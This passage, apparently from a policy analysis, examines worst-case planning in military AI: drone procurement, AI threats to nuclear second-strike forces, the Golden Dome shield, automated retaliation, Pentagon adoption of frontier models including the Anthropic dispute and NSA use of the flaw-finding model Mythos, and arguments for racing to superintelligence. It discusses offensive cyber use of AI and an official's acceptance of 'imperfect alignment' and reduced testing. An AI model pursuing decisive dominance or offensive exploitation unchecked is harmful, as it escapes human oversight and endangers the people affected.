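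Richardson's equations help show how this differs from peacetime planning. Combat reduces m, how much each side overestimates the other, because both armies keep testing their beliefs about each other. It also greatly increases k, how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. The two countries therefore arm very fast without the exaggerated threat estimates that can drive an arms race under worst-case planning.

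Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, called the war "a laboratory for the world". Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition between great powers by demonstrating new capabilities and spreading them. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share knowledge. They caution that their argument covers only the direction of the effect on competition, not its size, and that the risk of a great-power war may rise or fall depending on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

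If this account of the network is right, American planners have some reason to assume that Chinese officers know what Russian officers have learned. Chinese planners can likewise assume that American officers know what Ukraine has learned, because the United States supplies Ukraine and studies its methods. Each country will then prepare for a rival with combat-tested drones, even though the two are not fighting each other.

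### From Ukraine to the Taiwan Strait

In a speech on 30 September 2026, Hegseth said the lesson of the war was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that an army must be able to adapt (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). He announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt that will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to test and change weapons quickly. He wants to test drones in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat (Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026)).

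Ukraine's method would be easier to transfer to Taiwan than its particular drones, because the distances there are greater. Ukrainian units receive small drones by road and fly them over a nearby front line. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, well beyond the reach of most such drones, and American forces would have to bring theirs across the Pacific. The Pentagon seems to know this, since it wants to spend a quarter of the $53.6 billion on logistics. Ukraine's armed boats may be a better model. To invade Taiwan, China would have to send ships across open water, where cheap boats and flying drones could attack them, and Taiwan could store many of these weapons on the island before a war.

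The comparison also overstates the defender's advantages in some respects. China has a much larger navy than the fleet that Ukraine's boats confined, and it can draw on a huge civilian drone industry. The United States banned many Chinese-made drones and components in December 2025, so it is trying to match Chinese numbers without the cheapest suppliers. If both countries can make millions of drones, numbers alone will give neither an advantage.

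Time may matter even more. Ukraine and Russia have had more than four years to correct their mistakes, and the rapid adaptation that Hegseth admires depends on seeing the enemy's methods every day. A war over Taiwan might be decided in weeks, and then both sides would fight mostly with the drones and software they had at the start, which they would have chosen in peacetime without knowing the other's countermeasures.

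Drones also become less useful in storage. If, for illustration, new countermeasures made half of the remaining stock useless each year, a country that bought 100,000 drones in 2027 for a war in 2031 would have 6,250 usable ones left when it began. Software updates could slow this decline only if engineers knew what to fix. The country would do better to buy enough drones for training and the first weeks of a war, and to spend the rest of its budget on factories that can switch to new designs. Grey argued much the same in 1909, when he preferred expanding the capacity to build gun mountings over ordering eight battleships immediately.

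The dispute in Congress over one-time money therefore also concerns military readiness. If the senators are right that companies build factories only when they expect steady orders, $4 billion a year might prepare the United States better than a single payment of $54 billion, much of which would buy drones that are out of date before they are needed. The single payment makes more sense to planners who expect a war soon. Neither sum would prepare commanders to use the drones, and the Pentagon's deadline for establishing a pathway to the new command is 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

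## AI, missile defence and nuclear retaliation

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of them would survive a surprise strike and reach the attacker. Some analysts fear that AI will undermine this second-strike capability by finding mobile missile launchers and submarines, or by making missile defences far better. The strongest counterargument is that cheap countermeasures would defeat all three uses of AI. The United States is planning a missile shield called Golden Dome, which Russia and China describe as part of a preparation to strike first.

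### Why nuclear planners assume the worst

Nuclear planners have to estimate how many of their weapons would survive the rival's best attack, and a small error in judging the attack can greatly change that estimate. Suppose a country has 200 missiles on mobile launchers. If its rival can destroy 90% of them, 20 survive, but if it can destroy 99%, only two do. A missile defence that can stop ten missiles would make little difference against all 200, but it would stop half of the 20 survivors, or both of the two. A cautious planner therefore assumes that the rival's missiles and defences will both work, even though neither has been tested in a nuclear war.

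Because the whole country could be lost, a planner can justify a hedge against almost any threat he cannot rule out. American planners reasoned this way when they kept their extra warheads after learning that Soviet defences were weak.

### Finding launchers and submarines

To destroy a force of mobile launchers, an attacker needs to know the current location of every launcher. AI would have to combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals almost instantly, over a country the size of Russia or China. Project Maven showed that software can pick out vehicles in video, but it used drones flying over an enemy that had no real air defence. An intercontinental missile also takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could move anywhere within an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, though roads would narrow the search.

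Decoys are an obvious countermeasure. If a country has 100 launchers and builds nine decoys for each, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has 1,000 targets. Aiming two warheads at each target would take 2,000, more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each until it expired in February 2026. The decoys do have to be convincing. A plywood truck that never moves or gives off heat might pass for a launcher in a photograph, but not when software compares months of data from several kinds of sensor.

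AI would have to pick out the faint traces of submarines from the noise of the ocean, and the attacker would then have to sink every submarine on patrol at nearly the same moment. Missing one would be a disaster, because a single Russian submarine could launch an estimated 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads (Lamb and Grego, *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, 2026).

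James Fearon, an American political scientist, discusses these fears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He treats "transparent oceans", in which submarines can no longer hide, as a hypothetical danger. He reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not follow them. This would be expensive, but it shows that a country whose submarines could no longer hide at sea would still have options.

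### Stopping the missiles that survive

A defence against a weakened retaliation would have to tell warheads from decoys and assign an interceptor to each warhead within minutes. AI could plausibly help with both tasks, but it cannot make an interceptor fly faster or replace one that fails.

According to Lamb and Grego, the United States has spent more than $500 billion (in 2025 dollars) on missile defence over about seventy years, but no system has proved able to stop even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They expect that for the next 15 years the existing ground-based system will handle no more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

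An attacker can add decoys or fire more missiles at once. It can also use hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at very high speed, or a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a warhead part of the way around the Earth so it can arrive from an unexpected direction. A nuclear weapon also does not have to travel by missile. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a desperate government might hide small nuclear devices in the same way.

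### Would the countermeasures hold?

Fearon's main argument is that a disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to succeed, and nobody can rehearse the whole strike. Simple arithmetic supports him. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9%, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker would not know these percentages either, because AI can refine a simulation of such a war, but there is no real one to check it against.

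This arithmetic assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. An attack on the network that carries launch orders could disable many at once. Fearon takes this danger seriously and recommends isolating nuclear command systems more strictly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes, which hackers cannot reach. He also argues that most damage of this kind would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. However, some orders must travel by radio, and he says only that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to protect them.

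Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that combining so many doubtful sensor readings may be impossible for any computer. He also argues that a defender can make the problem as hard as it likes with decoys and other deception, probably with help from AI.

The claim that an attacker could not be confident of success is largely sound. But the same uncertainty means that a defender who plans for the worst cannot be confident that an attack would fail. If both sides plan this way, the attacker will not strike because its weapons may fail, but the defender will keep building up its forces because those weapons may work. Worst-case planning could therefore make a deliberate attack less likely and an arms race more likely.

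Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is improbable, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire. Some of the countermeasures would add to the danger. Decoys and printed codes threaten nobody, but the discovery of a nuclear device hidden in a foreign port could start the war it was meant to deter.

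### What Golden Dome would do

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile shield on 27 January 2025. Earlier US homeland defences were meant for small attacks by countries such as North Korea, but his order also covered missiles from Russia and China. In May he said the system would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

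The programme's initial goals have since become less ambitious. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, said that the first stage would deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, meaning an attempt to kill America's leaders before they could respond. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that this stage is due by 2028. A second stage, due in 2035, would add lasers and other technology that is not ready yet.

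Golden Dome includes the interceptors that Emil Michael mentioned to senators in May 2026, which would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile after launch. According to The Cipher Brief, he said that the shield had "an autonomous element", an interceptor in space that could "hopefully" hit a Chinese hypersonic missile before it released decoys and several warheads. Hitting the missile this early would avoid having to tell warheads from decoys, but it would leave almost no time for a person to approve each shot. People would mostly have to decide beforehand when to switch the system on and what it may attack. The system could mistakenly shoot down a rocket carrying a satellite.

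Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to help. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuelled missile could require at least 1,600 interceptors. He multiplies this by about 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million. That is too high, because interceptors out of reach of one launch site may be within reach of another. The multiplication works only for missiles fired together from the same area, but an attacker could choose to fire them that way.

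### Cost and progress

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO attributes about 70% of the acquisition cost to the space-based interceptors, which number 7,800 according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. By the physicists' estimate, that would be enough to stop about five modern missiles fired together, though faster interceptors or quicker decisions would raise that number.

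Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion through 2035. He told lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of an old system and "multiply it out", as NPR reported in *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate covers a longer period and a design of its own, which it called "one illustrative approach", according to AP's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO still expected a full-scale attack by Russia or China to overwhelm that design. It also said the strategic effects were unclear because they depended on how adversaries perceived the defence, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

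Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026. Trump wanted another $18 billion for fiscal 2027 through a party-line bill, the same route he chose for most of the drone money.

The Space Force has hired 12 companies to develop prototype interceptors, in contracts worth up to $3.2 billion. By the start of December the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other firms from work on software to manage the armed satellites, and two more from work on launching an interceptor from a spacecraft. Officials found their results insufficient at the first checkpoint, according to UA.News' *SpaceX drops out of US Golden Dome software competition*. This suggests that the autonomous part of Golden Dome was at an early stage six months after Michael described it, but not that the software is impossible, since competitions are meant to eliminate weak entries.

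Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump* reports that Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with space-based interceptors if he cannot get them at an acceptable cost. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 have also questioned the cost and the need.

### How Russia and China read it

In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Russia and China called the planned Golden Dome shield "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of seeking a first-strike capability, according to Liang's *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (2025). Their reasoning, quoted in *Golden Dome for America* by CSIS, a Washington research institute, is that American missiles would strike first and the defences would then repel "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". This is the calculation with 200 launchers from the point of view of the side that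 owns them.

The fear has some basis. Lamb and Grego note that some American experts want defences against smaller attacks, including "a ragged retaliation", the kind a country might manage after suffering a first strike.

Golden Dome's supporters also have a reasonable case. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* calls the shield a reasonable response to the Russian and Chinese threat and finds no sign that either country seeks a balance. Protecting leaders from a decapitation strike also helps ensure that they can order retaliation, which strengthens America's second-strike capability without weakening anyone else's. But an interceptor that can protect Washington from a surprise attack can also protect it from Russian retaliation. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said in August 2026 that Golden Dome had offensive capabilities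 despite its declared purpose, according to RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026).

Chinese and Russian analysts doubt that the full system will work or that future presidents will pay for it, and they admit that they do not know what it will contain. CSIS still thinks both countries may adjust their forces before the design is clear, partly because they see the programme as a sign of American hostility.

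Most of what they have actually built started earlier.

| Programme | Origin | What Golden Dome may change |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Russian efforts to get past American missile defences, under way since the early 2000s | More money and larger numbers |
| China's growth from 100–200 warheads in 2006 to more than 600 in 2026 | Well under way before Golden Dome | Another reason to continue |
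| China's fractional orbital bombardment system | China had tested it before its response to Golden Dome took shape | Further investment |

CSIS expects Beijing to treat Golden Dome as proof that it was right to expand its arsenal, though the expansion began before Golden Dome. The Russian weapons are better evidence that missile defence prompts a response, but they were a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, some two decades before Golden Dome. One possible newer response is a Chinese early-warning data platform that SpaceWar, relaying the South China Morning Post, describes as a "Chinese version of the Golden Dome". Early warning is useful to any nuclear power, so China may well have wanted the platform even without Golden Dome.

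American secrecy has given both countries more to worry about. In September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, publicly confirmed for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit. VietNamNet's *Phản ứng của Nga và Trung Quốc khi Mỹ đưa vũ khí* (2026) reported that it was unclear what they were or how long they had been there. They may be unrelated to Golden Dome, but a Russian planner cannot safely assume so. Sputnik's *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026) reported that the minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Washington had not notified Moscow and that Russia would "draw the appropriate conclusions". Russia's protests are hard to take at face value, since it reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

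### Automating retaliation

A government that fears a decapitation strike can also make retaliation depend less on its leaders. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, a system from the 1980s that Western writers nicknamed the "dead hand". By most accounts, officers would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker would gain the authority to launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Outsiders know little about its present condition.

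A leader who trusts a system to retaliate even if he dies does not have to fire at the first warning. But such a system makes a false alarm harder to stop, especially if software replaces the crew. If five countries each had a fully automatic system with a one in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one such launch over 50 years would be about 22%.

Rendall and colleagues cite the dead hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. These states also have the most reason to fear that AI will find their launchers. Using decoys to make the launchers harder to find would reduce the temptation to automate, and decoys, unlike an automated launch system, cannot start a war by mistake.

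### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". By July 2026 all five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises had made some commitment of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The factsheet lists none from North Korea or Israel.

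The United States, Russia and China word their positions on human control quite differently. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Russia said only that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role". It also opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. China said in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that weapons must remain under human control.

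Perimeter, as writers usually describe it, might have satisfied the 2024 statement, because a human crew made the final decision. It would not have met the American promise, because the crew would have been acting in place of a dead leader. None of the promises clearly covers the earlier stage, when a president may have minutes to respond to a software warning that an attack is under way. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". As of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were not discussing how to put it into practice.

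On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not agree on any concrete measures. The next day Ryabkov said that an agreement would also have to cover new military technologies. He saw no basis for expecting talks in the near future, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

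## Advanced AI models in military and intelligence use, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon began buying frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, from the companies that sell them to the public. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to adopt them quickly, arguing that moving slowly was riskier than accepting imperfections. Seven weeks later he blacklisted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because the company insisted on two limits on how they could be used. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American military networks, nonetheless kept using Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software.

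### The first contracts

OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each received one of the same size a month later. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the $800 million total depended on options the Pentagon might never exercise, and that the money was for widely available commercial technology. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from "warfighting" to logistics, according to contracts obtained by The Intercept (2026).

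These are small sums for the Pentagon. Its 2027 request for autonomous drones and their support was 68 times as large. A rival who judged American priorities by spending would therefore underestimate how widely the models are used. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis from Fudan University, cites a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million personnel used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months of its launch. The department has three million people, so that is over 40% of them. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks.

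Much of this use may be ordinary office work, but some of it is close to combat. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said American forces had used Palantir's Maven system in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven began as a tool for sorting drone video. By 2026 it also used Claude, and officials said it suggested targets for airstrikes.

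### "Speed wins"

Hegseth explained his reasoning in a Department of War (2026) memorandum of 9 January, writing that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how far a model does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and an opinion article in The Cipher Brief paraphrased him as accepting the risks of "moving imperfectly". On either reading, he was willing to accept more mistakes to save time.

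The memorandum names no rival and gives no estimate of what any rival's AI can do, though its classified annex may. Hegseth wrote that the United States was already ahead and that the pace of innovation in American companies was fuelling the race. He wanted their newest models in military use within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon was thus trying to keep up with its own country's technology industry, which fits rather well with what Conetta and Knight called a "solitary arms race" in 1998.

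Hegseth's comparison of risks is harder to make than the one in the earlier air-defence example, because the possible harm from adopting a model hastily is unknown. The model could itself cause a disaster by misidentifying a target or giving a commander false information in a crisis. A consistent worst-case planner would have to compare the worst result of delay with the worst result of haste, but Hegseth described neither.

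Suppose the chance of a major war in any year is 4%, and that fighting it with models three months older would add 5 units to American losses. Deploying models three months sooner would then prevent an expected 0.2 units of losses a year. If the shorter testing raises the yearly chance of a serious failure by two percentage points, deploying sooner reduces total expected losses only if such a failure would cause less than 10 units of losses. Different assumptions could change which choice is better, so the claim that slowness is riskier needs evidence about the losses from both older models and serious failures.

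Tests are one way to get that evidence, but Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech quoted by Air University, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". Planners who cut testing to save time also learn less about how dangerous a system is.

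War does not reliably produce evidence about the risks of military AI. On 28 February 2026 an explosion at a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 165 people, and an American official told the Associated Press that the strike was "very likely" American. The Fudan analysts declined to blame AI, because no public evidence showed that a model was involved. They pointed out that outsiders cannot see how AI is used on classified networks, so estimates of the risk might leave out even a fatal mistake.

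Hegseth's complaint about delay was reasonable. Joe Saunders, who heads a military software contractor, said that certifying a replacement system for the Pentagon's networks could take 12 to 18 months, by which time companies would have released much better models. Fast adoption makes sense for searching documents, where a clerk can easily catch an error. But Hegseth set the same 30-day goal for every level of the armed forces, and one of his seven lead projects covers everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

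### The presidential directives of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which companies could let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Three days later he signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". It also directed them to help companies protect those models from foreign theft, which GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) treated as its second main aim.

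Trump justified the hurry partly by writing that rivals were using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The public text of the memorandum gives no example. In it, he also told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on threatening foreign AI, which may eventually show whether his claim was right.

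Trump's June memorandum was more careful than Hegseth's in requiring AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and giving agencies 120 days to propose standard methods of testing them. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, saw considerable continuity with the Biden administration in how the memorandum held commanders responsible, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). He thought it remained to be seen whether officials would carry it out.

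### A model that can patch a network or break into it

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws that intruders could exploit. The company gave access to only about 40 organisations, saying that the model's offensive abilities were too dangerous for a wider release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that most of the organisations whose use was known were searching their own systems for flaws, and cited sources who said that the NSA was also using the model.

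*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites officials who said that the NSA was using Mythos to test the American military's defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The officials called the work "experimental". Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had placed a handful of engineers inside the agency, but that the Financial Times's sources did not know whether they were helping with active operations. The public evidence therefore shows preparation for attack but does not establish whether any attack has taken place.

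The case for using advanced AI models in cyber defence is strong. During the Biden administration, China broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in two campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Investigators found the intruders already inside these systems, so this threat is better documented than most in the history of worst-case planning. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos.

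A Chinese official could accept all of that and still be alarmed. Much of the world runs the same operating systems and network equipment, so a flaw found in an American network may also exist in a Chinese one. Suppose Mythos finds 100 such flaws. If the NSA tells the manufacturers about 90, they can publish repairs that Chinese users can install too. The NSA can keep the other 10 secret for spying, though that would leave some American computers exposed. The official sees 90 repairs, which are real evidence of defensive work, but cannot tell whether the agency kept any other flaws secret, or how many.

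American behaviour gives the official more reason to worry. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said it would not be misplaced to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, partly for fear that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence users would get them, then lifted the ban about two weeks later. American officials were judging the models by what a rival could do with them, and Chinese officials can do the same. The 30-day early access in Trump's executive order gives American agencies time to protect themselves, but foreign governments can see that the agencies might also use it to exploit flaws that nobody else has found.

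Beijing saw Mythos and other American models as potential offensive weapons, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ukrainian in УНН's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026). Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, said that Chinese officials seemed more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons because they recognised a gap that might favour the United States. So alarm about a rival's AI models can also make a government more willing to negotiate.

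### The dispute with Anthropic

Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions" in Anthropic's contract, including a ban on using its AI to plan strikes. After months of negotiation, the company demanded only that its AI not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January memorandum had meanwhile ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into all AI contracts within 180 days. He argued that Raytheon does not tell the government how to use its missiles.

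In February Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop both limits. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to cooperate, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but said some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do". Michael accused the company of lying, and MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* quoted him as saying he did not want to call Amodei "for permission to shoot down an enemy drone swarms".

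On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", apparently the first time the government had done this to an American firm. A week earlier the Pentagon had valued Claude enough to demand its use without limits. An internal memo of 6 March gave military commanders and contractors 180 days to remove the products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The memo allowed exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative.

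Removing Claude was slow because it had been the first model approved for classified networks, and American forces were using it in the war with Iran. Staff told Military Times that they considered Claude better than the alternatives (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). Some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

In mid-July the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove all Anthropic products from the software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. It also told them that its instructions could change again depending on the outcome of the litigation. A Pentagon official said that this guidance was temporary and that the ban was absolute.

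The courts then disagreed. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk under two separate laws, so losing one case would not remove the other label (财联社, *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧*, 2026). On 27 August a judge in California ruled for Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish the company for refusing its terms. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Officials had already told Vincent about the move to other companies' models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). After the appeal the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Taken literally, that includes the NSA, which is part of the department.

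### Safeguards under pressure to keep up

The evidence only partly supports the view that fear of China destroyed this safeguard. The Pentagon maintained that the law and its own rules already prohibited the two uses Anthropic objected to. If so, keeping Claude with both limits would not have interfered with anything the Pentagon planned to do. Replacing Claude took months of work, so an official who believed above all that "speed wins" would have kept it.

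The Pentagon's stronger argument was that a company able to switch off or restrict a model that soldiers rely on might do so in the middle of a war. Amodei denied that Anthropic had tried to limit particular operations, but Trump's June memorandum applies worst-case planning to suppliers by requiring that no company even have "the capability" to disable such a system without government approval. The Pentagon's concern is legitimate, since voters did not choose Amodei to decide how the country fights, but a contract could guarantee continued service and still prohibit some uses.

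Pressure to keep up protected Anthropic's place at the NSA, where one recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would be "unilateral disarmament". Competition among suppliers also weakened the company's position in the dispute, because OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as soon as the talks broke down. A single company's refusal to sell cannot keep a limit in force if its competitors will sell without one.

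| Limit on military use | Who set it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic | The Pentagon replaced the company's models |
| Similar wording in Google's classified contract | Google and the Pentagon | It remains, but Google reportedly cannot veto lawful operations |
| Human judgement over the use of force (Directive 3000.09) | The Pentagon | Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year |
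| Systems must be reliable and controllable | The president | Agencies must write the tests |

All the remaining limits depend on the government enforcing them against itself. Congress could set firmer ones, but in February senators were far from agreement. Angus King, an independent, called Anthropic's limits "common sense" and said Congress was "stymied" by the complexity of the subject. Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought it was too early to decide.

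### Chinese reactions and Chinese use

On 11 March, China's defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, commented on the American purchases. He opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance" and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives or dies, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He also said that the world of the film *The Terminator* could come true, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026). Jiang was making propaganda, but he did not have to exaggerate the American aim, because Hegseth's memorandum repeatedly gives its goal as "Military AI Dominance".

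The Fudan researchers wrote, in more measured terms, that one country's faster use of AI in military and intelligence work would probably lead others to adjust and feel pressure to catch up. They also noted that the American ban on Anthropic had exceptions, and inferred that the security agencies depended on its models. Their analysis suggests that Chinese readers follow these disputes closely enough to distinguish what American officials announce from what they do.

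Outsiders know less about how the Chinese armed forces use comparable models. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), an American think tank, argued that Chinese military AI is better understood as an "adoption contest", over how quickly units put new tools to use, than as a technology contest. The Cipher Brief's article claimed that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. That claim is about political systems and does not show that Chinese units have adopted anything. It also understates American speed, if a Pentagon official was right that the department recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

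American experts estimated in August 2026 that China was six months or less behind in the most advanced models, though probably years behind in making the chips those models require. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download and modify. A Chinese military unit can use one without signing a contract, so procurement records would understate their spread. The Pentagon can also download these models and measure what they can do, which British planners could not do with German battleships in 1909. Chinese planners have no such access to Mythos and have to estimate its abilities from what Americans say about it.

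## The race to superintelligence

Some American officials and technologists fear that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could permanently dominate every other country. In 1909 British planners misjudged how fast Germany could build battleships, but they knew what a battleship could do. Nobody has seen a superintelligence or knows whether anyone can build one. Planners therefore have much less evidence than in the earlier cases, but they imagine a larger loss.

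### The argument for racing

The argument for an American race has five steps:

1. Companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people.
2. AGI will take over AI research, each generation of models will help to design a better one, and superintelligence will soon follow.
3. The first country to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, which other countries can neither resist nor deter.
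4. If China gets there first, it will use this advantage to dominate the United States permanently.
5. The United States must therefore get there first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his forecast that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

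The original Manhattan Project was a hedge against a worst case, a German atomic bomb. American leaders learned late in the war that Germany had come nowhere near building one. Supporters of the commission could answer that the American bomb worked and that these leaders were glad to have it first.

The commission asked for AGI, but being first to AGI may bring a much smaller advantage than being first to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another country built it first. If AI changes the world gradually, as industrialisation did, rivals can probably keep up.

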